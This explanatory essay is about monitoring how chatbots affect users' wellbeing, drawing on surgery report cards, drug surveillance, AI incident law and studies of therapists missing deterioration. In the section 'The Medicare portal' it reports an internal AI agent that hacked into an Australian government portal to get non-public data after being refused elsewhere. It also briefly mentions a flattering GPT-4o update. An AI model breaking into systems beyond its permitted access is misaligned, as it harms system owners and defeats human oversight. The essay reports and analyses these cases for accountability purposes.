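Monitoring can also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful and useful because they think somebody is watching. Someone with frightening thoughts might hide them from a chatbot that would have suggested a crisis line. They might also give cheerful answers to a survey, so monitoring would be worst at finding the people who most need help.

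It is unclear how often this happens. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes users' anger at the referrals, but angry people may keep using a product as before. Better evidence comes from outside AI. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after news reports in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading an encyclopaedia carries little risk, so people might be at least as cautious about confessing something to a chatbot. But many people confide in chatbots knowing that companies keep the messages.

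The fear is more reasonable when a company uses the same records to help people and to punish them. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A developer could keep its outcome survey separate from this kind of enforcement, so that no answer could lead to a ban or a call to the police.

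A promise not to act on survey answers would be hard to keep in an emergency. If a user answers "almost always" to a question about suicidal thoughts, the company must either break its promise or leave that person in danger. To avoid this choice, the app could automatically show crisis contacts to anyone who gives such an answer, without alerting staff. The company could also leave the question out and accept that it will learn less.

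Surveys are also a nuisance, and Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the unsettled questions in AI monitoring. A one-minute survey every two weeks would take each user 26 minutes a year, or about 43 million hours across 100 million users. With a sample of 10,000, the total would be about 4,300 hours. A bigger problem is that bored people stop answering or tick the same box for every question. The company could replace the people in its sample every few months, but it would then miss harms that take longer to develop.

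### Surgeons' report cards

Measuring people's performance can also distort their behaviour. If a chatbot company stood to lose customers or a licence when its users got worse, it could improve its figures by helping those users or getting rid of them. The best-known evidence on this danger comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations in 1990, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992.

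Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. In New York's method, a statistical model uses facts such as age and heart function to predict how many of a surgeon's patients would die with average care. The adjusted rate is actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, multiplied by the state's average death rate. If a surgeon has eight deaths where the model predicts five, and the state average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 8/5 × 3% = 4.8%.

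Surgeons who don't fully trust this adjustment may have reason to avoid very ill patients. They can notice frailty that the model leaves out, and for a surgeon who does 100 operations a year, one extra death raises the unadjusted death rate by a percentage point. Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania. Of the heart surgeons, 63% admitted being less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for them.

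Other researchers found good results. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among elderly patients within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. They also looked for signs that surgeons were turning patients away, and found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for their operation had fallen.

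These death rates include only people who had the operation. If surgeons had turned away some of the sickest patients, the rates could have fallen even if surgery had not improved, because the adjustment corrected only for the aspects of illness it included. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore also followed elderly people admitted to hospital with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after the report cards.

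The study found that bypass operations in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. The number of operations rose, and very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit. But across all heart attack patients, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, so it does not rule out a lasting benefit from the report cards, and it measures illness roughly, from earlier hospital use. Still, it handles patient selection better than the studies with more encouraging results, so its evidence of harm to the sickest patients deserves considerable weight.

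A chatbot company could avoid difficult cases more easily, by making its system refuse to discuss depression or by closing the accounts of people who seemed unstable. It could describe both as safety measures, and sometimes they would be. The design of Dranove and colleagues' study suggests guarding against this by counting everyone who came for help, including people the chatbot turned away. The company could then no longer improve its figures simply by sending people elsewhere, though it would need a way to follow them after they left.

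Another safeguard is to use the results to learn rather than to punish. During the same period, heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their death rates confidentially, visited one another's hospitals and trained in ways to improve care. O'Connor and colleagues (1996) found that hospital deaths after bypass surgery fell by 24%. Death rates were also falling in Massachusetts, which published no report cards at the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does suggest that surgeons can improve without public exposure. American aviation works on a similar principle. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

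A developer could likewise let its safety team study bad outcomes without tying those outcomes to anyone's bonus or to a public ranking. Employees would then have less reason to hide bad results or avoid vulnerable users. But if nobody outside the company saw the figures, users and regulators would have to trust the company's claim that it had acted on them.

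## The case for monitoring that outsiders can check

A developer that surveys its users every fortnight still chooses the questions, sets the threshold for an alarm and decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about it. Some researchers therefore regard such monitoring as self-assessment until outsiders can inspect the evidence or supply some of their own. The argument doesn't depend on companies being dishonest. Lambert's group found that therapists, who were presumably sincere, couldn't tell which patients would end up worse.

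Advocates of outside monitoring disagree about who should do it. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should take the lead because the evidence is scattered among companies. When Duolingo builds a language tutor on GPT-4, for example, it receives its learners' usage data. OpenAI also processes that data, but its customers often expect it not to examine the contents. Neither company necessarily knows how the tutor affects the learners. Stein and colleagues want to link records of how people use AI to records of incidents and wider effects, and they think governments are best placed to obtain both.

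*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the people affected by AI systems, who may notice failures that no expert thought to test for. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) focuses on independent researchers who find faults in these systems. It calls for companies to accept reports of faults in a standard form and to promise not to sue people who test in good faith.

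### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to trace what followed. The agent was an internal one, without a public model's usual safeguards, and was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

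| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

Each delay had a different cause. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after another incident in July. It then chose to wait another 29 days. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it meant to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The last nine days passed inside the Australian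 government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency then took several days to confirm the problem and pass the news upwards.

The Australian prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

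A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Those two weeks matter because, until the email arrived, the agency could neither close the hole nor check for itself what the agent had taken. But a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would not shorten the first 54 days, and a prompt report is of little use if the recipient isn't ready to read it.

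This was a break-in by an unreleased system, and OpenAI's records preserved enough evidence to find it two months later. Such a search might never find a user who slowly withdraws from friends while talking to a chatbot, so that kind of harm could go undetected for much longer.

### Incident reports and flaw reports

An incident report is an account of a harm or near miss that someone sends to a company, a regulator or a public database. Several databases already collect reports about AI, mostly from the news. Dai and colleagues point out that an entry may not involve a system failing. One describes the New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. Counting these entries roughly measures how often AI is in the news, which differs considerably from how often it causes harm.

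A flaw report describes a fault in the system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. For example, a researcher might discover that a certain style of question gets a chatbot to recommend dangerous diets. Because rival models often share such weaknesses, Longpre and colleagues want a central body to pass each report to every company that may be affected. This helps more with faults that someone can demonstrate on request than with harm that builds up over months.

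Both kinds of report also tend to get problems fixed one at a time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data.

### Aggregated individual reporting

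Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports until they reveal a pattern. Their scheme, aggregated individual reporting, works in three steps:

1. People affected by one particular system report their own experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
3. When the reports meet some condition, such as an unusual number of similar complaints, the administrator takes a corresponding action.

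One example is a hospital system that uses an AI scribe to write up doctors' appointments. Clinicians report its mistakes and include the scribe's text and their own corrections. A single wrong dose might be a fluke, but if the reports show that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its clinicians and tell the scribe's developer.

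As another example, suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and a nonprofit invites applicants to report unfair treatment. Black applicants make up 10% of all applicants but 30% of those who report, so they are (30/10) ÷ (70/90), or about 3.9 times, as likely to report as other applicants. This could be partly because the nonprofit is better known among Black applicants. If the nonprofit assumes that this makes them at most twice as likely to report the same experience, a gap of at least 1.9 times remains unexplained. With a threshold of 1.5, the nonprofit would start gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

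The weak point is the assumption of "at most twice", which the nonprofit can't confirm from the reports. If the true figure were four times, there might be no discrimination. The nonprofit would also need statistics designed for repeated checks, since looking at the data every week makes it more likely that the results will cross the threshold by chance.

What a monitoring scheme can achieve depends largely on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed the model and can change it back, but it can also ignore what it learns. A hospital can't alter the AI scribe, but as a customer it has influence over the developer. An outside body may have only the reports, but it can take them to journalists or a court.

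Some evidence suggests that pooling complaints makes them harder to dismiss. Dai and colleagues think it helps explain why OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update so quickly in April 2025. Likes and reposts on Twitter had made it obvious that many users had the same complaint. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises, including spiritual delusions, that seemed to have developed over weeks of using ChatGPT. Those posts led to magazine stories but no comparably swift action.

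Dai and colleagues suspect that the Reddit posts and magazine features came across as separate personal tragedies. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that a company can reverse a bad update in a day but can't fix a problem that builds up over long conversations as quickly. Two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered more. But the comparison shows why social media is a poor reporting system, since people share screenshots of absurd flattery because they're funny, while a fault that affects a few people in an embarrassing way may never spread.

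Purpose-built schemes have done better. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install an extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data, has helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. Both projects were designed to measure something specific, so they are weaker evidence that open-ended reports would reveal harms nobody expected.

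### Access for researchers and auditors

Reports come only from people who have noticed a problem and connected it with the system. To find other people affected, researchers need data on ordinary users, and companies own most of it. Some researchers have instead asked people to donate their conversations. The WildChat dataset came from people who received free use of a chatbot in return for letting researchers keep what they wrote. People who accept such an offer probably confide less than those who talk to a chatbot in private.

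Stein and colleagues suggest several ways for governments to obtain better data. AI companies could volunteer regular totals, such as the number of requests that concern therapy. British payment firms similarly volunteer totals to the Office for National Statistics. But the companies most willing to share data may not be the ones that most need watching. Governments could also require the data. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the statistics office compel businesses to answer its surveys.

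Usage totals measure only outputs, so researchers would still have to find out how people fared. A university could recruit consenting users, get their hours of use from the company, and ask about their mood and friendships for a year. The company would not choose the questions or decide whether to publish the answers. This would be harder with open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, so no single company holds the usage records. Any such project would also raise the privacy objections to collecting intimate data.

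An outside auditor has the narrower job of checking monitoring that the company already does. The auditor could resurvey some of the company's users, confirm that staff set the alarm threshold before seeing the results, and compare the list of alarms with the company's responses, in case the monitoring works well but nobody pays attention to it.

Independent monitoring is hard to fund. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring funded by industry can be poor unless the incentives are right, while independent bodies often lack money and access. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract may hesitate to criticise it. Auditors would be less dependent on developers if a levy on developers funded the audits and a regulator chose the auditor.

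### Waiting for reports and searching records

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem, since trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect. They wait for reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers (passive surveillance) and also search the health records of large populations for harm that nobody has reported (active surveillance).

VAERS, the American system for vaccine reports, relies on people to submit them. Its staff look for combinations of a vaccine and a medical event that turn up more often than expected. In 1999, reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in 15 infants led health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed the link. The obstruction was rare and usually followed soon after the dose, the kind of harm people connect with a vaccine.

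Heart attacks are harder to trace to a drug because they are common. Suppose 100,000 people take a new painkiller for a year and 150 of them have heart attacks, when 100 would be normal. The drug has caused 50 heart attacks, but each doctor sees a patient in their sixties with a common illness and has no reason to blame a painkiller. A regulator that waits for reports may receive almost none, but one that searches medical records can compare the 150 with the number among similar people who take another drug, and will probably notice the excess.

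Graham and colleagues (2005) searched the records of about 1.4 million patients of a Californian health insurer and found that people taking the painkiller Vioxx had roughly 60% higher odds of a serious heart problem than people taking a rival drug. The manufacturer had already withdrawn Vioxx because of a clinical trial. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a permanent system for such searches, now called Sentinel.

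Active searches also have gaps, because they find only what somebody thought to look for and a doctor wrote down. They miss symptoms that people put up with at home, and the groups being compared may differ in ways the records don't show. Reports are better at revealing unexpected problems. Dai and colleagues recount that doctors were the first to notice heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and that later analysis of VAERS reports helped establish that the extra risk was confined to younger men. The researchers argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified that group sooner.

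AI so far has only patchy passive monitoring, which relies on people to report harm. The "yellow card" platform that Dohnány and colleagues propose for chatbots would improve it. Active monitoring would need records that connect people's use of chatbots with their later hospital visits, debts or lost jobs, and no body holds such records. Without them, monitoring can miss harms such as loneliness and depression, which, like heart attacks, are common and have many causes. A person whose depression deepens after six months of using a chatbot may never think to report it.

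### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws require a company to report certain serious incidents once it knows of them, but not to find out how its users are doing.

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants or assessing credit but usually not a general chatbot. The two main provisions are *Article 72* and *Article 73*, and the European Commission publishes their current wording. Article 72 requires a provider to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider could fulfil much of this monitoring duty by measuring outputs such as error rates.

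Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating must meet the same deadline, but it may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

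The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of "potentially harmful patterns" as one aim of the incident-reporting rule, but the rule seems better suited to single disasters. If ten thousand people each became a little more anxious, that might be a very harmful pattern without producing one reportable incident.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of this. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from August 2028, a delay of 12 months according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so they seem to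 have applied on paper since August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, there are in effect no high-risk systems for those articles to cover.

The Omnibus also softened the monitoring duty. Companies must still keep a monitoring plan, but the Commission no longer has to write a binding template for it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

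In another respect, the amendments strengthened outside checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, inspect the premises of companies it oversees, copy their data and question their staff. The Office can also order a company to preserve records or provide access to an AI system, and it can appoint independent auditors. It can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, without waiting for the company to report. But these powers are for enforcing the AI Act, and if the Act doesn't require a company to measure its users' outcomes, inspectors may find that no measurements exist.

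The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to mental health, which could include a psychosis caused by a chatbot. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release and to give some independent evaluators free access. However, they monitor for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not have to follow users over time.

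California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as catastrophes, stolen models and models that escape control. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary.

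From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts, which is the closest any of these laws comes to outcome monitoring. But referrals are an output, and a rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean either that the chatbot had got better at recognising people in crisis or that more of its users were in crisis.

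| Rule | Duty to report incidents | Duty to measure users' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | None | Only where needed to check a high-risk system's compliance |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | None |
| EU code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days | None for ordinary use, though signatories monitor for large-scale risks |
| SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None |
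| SB 243 | None for single cases, but a yearly count of crisis referrals | Partial, for suicidal thoughts |

Most of these duties would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach even if it had happened in Europe or California. The agent was not a high-risk product on the market, and nobody was injured. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering it, but a report under the code would go to the AI Office in Brussels, and that alone would not have warned the agency whose website had the security flaw.

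### Liability and the incentive not to look

Requiring developers to report what they know can discourage them from finding out more. If a survey showed that a chatbot's teenage users were becoming more depressed, the developer might have to tell a regulator, and lawyers for injured users could ask for the figures. A competitor that had never run the survey would have no figures to disclose.

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at the NIST workshops on monitoring complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and said that some organisations benefit from hiding information that would be useful to society. Published research that Rao and colleagues reviewed gives legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons for secrecy. This evidence consists of anonymous remarks and other researchers' judgments, so it doesn't show how often companies have hidden bad results.

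One reply is to make monitoring compulsory. If every developer of a popular companion chatbot had to run the same survey, none would gain an advantage by not knowing the results. Another is to protect those who report, as American aviation does for pilots who report their own mistakes. But Stein and colleagues note that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. A regulator could instead keep the details of each report confidential and publish the totals. The objection is therefore strong against a reporting duty on its own, but much weaker if the company also has a duty to monitor.

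Even a company that wanted to share would still face some barriers. Rao and colleagues describe developers who can't tell how their models are being used unless deployers tell them. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Some workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and each incident database has its own inclusion criteria. Agreeing on a common reporting form and a single place to send it would take little effort compared with the other remedies.

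### Missing denominators and news coverage

Reports show how many complaints were made, but not how many people could have complained. Ten thousand reports about a chatbot with 500 million users amount to one for every 50,000 people. A hundred reports about an app with 100,000 users amount to one for every 1,000, which is 50 times the rate. Even those rates would be hard to compare if one product had a prominent report button and the other had it deep in a menu.

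Drug regulators partly get around not knowing how many people use a product by comparing shares of reports, a measure called the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 4% of all reports about one chatbot mention delusions, against 1% of reports about other chatbots. The ratio is 4, and calculating it doesn't require user numbers. The ratio can mislead, because a chatbot that draws few reports about other problems will have a high share of reports about delusions. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, starting by asking the developer for its user numbers. Stein and colleagues' proposal to link incidents with usage data would make that routine.

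News coverage also distorts incident counts. NIST's workshop participants observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the press reports. After a widely read story about a chatbot and a suicide, people will look back at their own experiences and send in reports they would otherwise never have written. The monthly total may jump even if the chatbot has not changed.

An administrator can correct for some of this by recording when each event happened as well as when it was reported. If the events are spread over two years, the jump probably comes from publicity. If they cluster in the weeks after a model update, the update deserves a closer look, whatever prompted people to write. The administrator could also invite reports from a random sample of users every month, whether or not the product is in the news. Many would ignore the invitation, and Rao and colleagues report a worry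 that mainly unhappy people would answer. But if that tendency stayed fairly constant, a sudden change in the answers would still be informative.

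## Do practitioners misjudge how their cases turn out?

A therapist can be wrong about her results in three ways. She can rank herself too high among her peers, overestimate how many of her clients get better, or fail to notice that a particular client is getting worse. These mistakes can occur separately, so a therapist who correctly believes that 8% of her clients deteriorate may still not know which ones. The case for outcome monitoring depends mainly on missed deterioration. The evidence that therapists miss it is fairly strong, although the best-known figure, one case recognised out of 40, probably overstates how often they do.

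### Ranking oneself too high

For *An investigation of self-assessment bias in mental health providers*, Walfish and colleagues mailed a survey to 500 American professionals in private practice, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. The 129 who replied rated their own skill, on average, near the 80th percentile of their profession. A quarter rated themselves at the 90th percentile or higher, and none below the 50th.

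This result could not be accurate for a whole profession, because half its members must fall below the median. But only 26% of the people approached replied. The most skilled 26% would have a true average at the 87th percentile, so the result is possible without any bias, but it is unlikely that skill determined almost perfectly who answered the letter. The wording of the question is a more plausible problem. It gave 75% as an example of "above average", and 75 was the most common answer, so some respondents may have meant only that they were fairly good.

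Parker and Waller (2014), in *Factors related to psychotherapists' self-assessment when treating anxiety and other disorders*, found a smaller bias in Britain. On a scale where 50 meant average and 100 meant the best, therapists gave themselves a mean of 65.7, and a few rated themselves below average. Only 195 of the 801 therapists approached gave usable answers, so non-response is a problem here too, and Parker and Waller acknowledge that more skilled therapists may have been more willing to take part. Therapists with more years in practice also rated themselves higher, although the research Parker and Waller cite suggests that results don't improve with experience.

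Research on doctors goes further by comparing their self-ratings with outside measures. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 17 studies containing 20 such comparisons. In 13 of them, self-ratings had little, no, or an inverse relationship to the outside measure, and in the other seven the relationship was positive. In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

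The review is good evidence that doctors judge their own skill poorly, but it doesn't show that they overrate themselves on average. A weak relationship between self-ratings and outside measures could also arise if good doctors were too modest. The outside measures also concerned competence, which is closer to an output than to an outcome, and a doctor could misjudge her skill and still know how her patients are doing.

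Therapists are also sometimes too pessimistic. *Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients' alliance* cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which therapists underestimated their patients' ratings of the working relationship by 0.63 standard deviations. A therapist may therefore worry too much about whether a patient likes the sessions and too little about whether the sessions are helping.

How a therapist ranks matters less for monitoring than the other two questions, because even excellent therapists have clients who get worse. Walfish and colleagues cite a study of 71 therapists in which some clients of the most effective 10% deteriorated.

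### Overestimating the average result

On average, the therapists in Walfish and colleagues' survey believed that 77% of their clients got better and 3.7% got worse. Nearly half said that none got worse. Nobody measured how those clients fared, so the researchers could only compare the therapists' estimates with results from elsewhere, as Parker and Waller also had to do.

The size of the error depends on the comparison. Parker and Waller cite several studies of everyday practice. Hansen and colleagues (2002) examined a large group of American patients in many kinds of service. Westbrook and Kirk (2005) followed British patients in cognitive behavioural therapy, and Schindler and colleagues (2011) followed patients who had the same therapy for depression.

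| | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American therapists' estimates | 77% | About 19% | 3.7% |
| British therapists' estimates | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| Measured by Hansen and colleagues | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Measured by Westbrook and Kirk | 48% | 48% | 2–3% |
| Measured by Schindler and colleagues | 73% | 25% | 2% |

Therapists believe that more than twice as many clients get better as Hansen's figures show, but the American therapists' estimate is close to Schindler's figure. Their estimate of how many clients get worse is less than half of Hansen's figure but higher than the other two. The common claim that therapists underestimate deterioration is therefore true only when compared with Hansen's American figure.

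The definitions differ as well. Walfish and colleagues asked about "significant symptom reduction" and let therapists decide what was significant. A client whose distress score falls by 10 points may seem clearly better to her therapist, but she counts as unchanged if the threshold for reliable change is 14.

Even some of the therapists who said that no client got worse may have been right. If 8% of clients deteriorate, a therapist with 20 clients has a 19% chance of seeing no deterioration (0.92^20 ≈ 0.19). If the rate is 3%, the chance is 54%. The survey didn't specify a period, so some respondents may have been thinking of a few recent clients.

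A better test compares therapists' estimates with measured results for the same clients, so the choice of comparison clinic can't explain any gap between them. Walfish and colleagues report that in a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues, therapists' estimates implied that 91% of clients would have a positive outcome, but only 40% did.

Another study, from 2019, found no general optimism among therapists. It compared how 69 therapists and their 1,080 patients rated the patients' improvement on the same scale, and the averages did not differ significantly. This is the best evidence against the idea that therapists overestimate how much their patients improve. But both ratings were impressions of change, and patients may also misremember how bad things were at the start. The averages could also match even if therapists misjudged individual patients. If a therapist rates one failing patient two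 points too high and one recovering patient two points too low, the errors cancel out in her average.

In *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness*, Constantino, Boswell and colleagues compared 50 therapists' beliefs about their effectiveness with the measured results of 1,363 of their patients across 12 problem areas, such as anxiety, sleep and substance misuse. A statistical model predicted each patient's improvement from their starting symptoms and circumstances. The researchers classed a therapist as effective in an area if their average patient reliably did better than predicted, ineffective if the average patient did worse, and neutral otherwise.

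At least half of the therapists rated themselves too highly in seven areas, including anxiety (82%) and depression (76%). In the other five areas, including sleep and substance misuse, most classified themselves correctly.

Both results are less clear than they look. When a therapist called herself "usually effective" with anxiety, the researchers took her to be claiming better results than the model predicted, but she may have meant only that her anxious clients usually improve. If so, the study exaggerates the overconfidence. The apparent accuracy is also hard to interpret, because most therapists were neutral in most areas, so anyone who rated herself neutral was probably right. For psychosis, 62% of the therapists classified themselves correctly, but 76% would have been correct if everyone had answered "neutral".

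In 11 of the 12 areas, therapists predicted their own classification no better than chance. Psychosis was the exception, but only one of the six therapists who were ineffective there recognised that they were. Some of this failure may come from the classifications, since each relied on only 16 to 30 patients. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy published an analysis in which differences between therapists looked larger when each had few clients, which suggests that many of those differences were noise. One of Constantino's co-authors also runs the company that owns the questionnaire. Still, the study gives little reason to trust a therapist's opinion about which problems she treats best.

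### Missing the client who is getting worse

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical rule. Lambert, one of the researchers, gives the fullest account. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals recorded after every session whether they thought the client would end treatment worse off than at the start, and whether the client was already worse off that day. The therapists knew the purpose of the study and how the questionnaire defined deterioration, but they couldn't see the scores. The researchers also told them that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate.

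At that rate, about 44 of the 550 clients would deteriorate. The therapists predicted that three would. By the end of treatment, 40 had deteriorated, including one of those three, whose therapist was a trainee. The experienced professionals didn't identify any of the 40.

Lambert reports that the rule, which compares each client's scores with an expected course, identified 36 of the 40 clients who deteriorated. The original paper gives a detection rate of 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* reports 36 deteriorated patients out of 492 in the same study, so the figures may cover different groups of clients.

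The 85% is the more informative figure. An alarm at the last session is nearly certain to be right, because the same score triggers the alarm and defines the outcome. The rule had an advantage throughout, since it used early answers to a questionnaire to predict later answers to the same one.

These detection rates also leave out false alarms. If only about a fifth of the flagged clients deteriorated, as Lambert reports for his system in general, the results would look roughly like this:

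| | Clients flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 3 | 1 | 39 | 2 |
| Questionnaire rule | About 180 | 36 | 4 | About 144 |

By this estimate, the therapists were right about 93% of the clients and the rule about only 73%, because the therapists almost always predicted that a client would not deteriorate. But overall accuracy is a poor way to judge an alarm, because a missed deterioration and an unnecessary conversation count equally as errors. The rule was also far better than guessing, since flagging 180 clients at random would have caught about 13 of the 40.

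The yes-or-no question may have made the therapists look worse than they were. A therapist who thought a client had a 30% chance of ending up worse would sensibly have answered no, even if she was worried about that client and watching closely. The result of one in 40 therefore shows that therapists rarely thought deterioration was the most likely outcome, which is a less serious failing than never suspecting it.

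The therapists also struggled to judge the client's condition that day, which didn't require a forecast. According to Lambert, they rated nearly 40% of clients as improved when those clients were reporting more symptoms than at the start. Some of those increases were probably too small to be reliable.

For *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) searched five years of records at an American university counselling centre for sessions at which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. They then read the notes therapists had written afterwards, rather than asking the therapists. Therapists recorded that the client was worse in 15 of the 70 notes (21%) and that the client had improved in two. They didn't mention progress in 41, and in the rest they recorded no change or gave only the score.

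Remembering how someone seemed a month ago is hard, so the researchers also looked for clients whose scores had worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next. These cases should have been the easiest to notice, but therapists recorded the worsening in 13 of 41 notes (32%).

Notes are an imperfect guide to what a therapist noticed. Some therapists may have recognised a bad week, expected it to pass and written about something else. Some would have been right, because a single bad score doesn't mean that the treatment will fail. But it is harder to believe that so many therapists noticed a 30-point jump and didn't think it worth recording. Clients filled in the questionnaire before each session, but therapists often didn't score it until afterwards, so they may not have known about the jump during the session.

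The researchers also surveyed 36 other therapists about how they knew when a client was deteriorating. Thirty-two said they looked for worsening symptoms, and only four mentioned a rating scale. The response rate was 13%, so the survey isn't a reliable guide to the profession, but the case notes cast doubt on the method most of these therapists relied on.

In the largest study, a German one called *Out of sight, out of mind?* (2022), the psychologist Tim Kaiser and colleagues compared clinicians' ratings with patients' own questionnaires for 20,882 people treated in hospital for depression. More than 1,000 of them had deteriorated according to their questionnaires (Kaiser, *Feedback tools in psychotherapy*, 2025). Clinicians recognised the deterioration in 2% of these patients when rating how much they had improved, and in 0.6% when rating their general functioning.

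The choice of scale made much more difference for patients who had not changed. Clinicians agreed with 57.7% of them on the functioning scale but only 7.8% on the improvement scale. Kaiser reports that therapists almost always agreed with patients who reported a good outcome. This is weak evidence that therapists can judge outcomes, because a therapist who rates everyone as improved will agree with every patient who improved.

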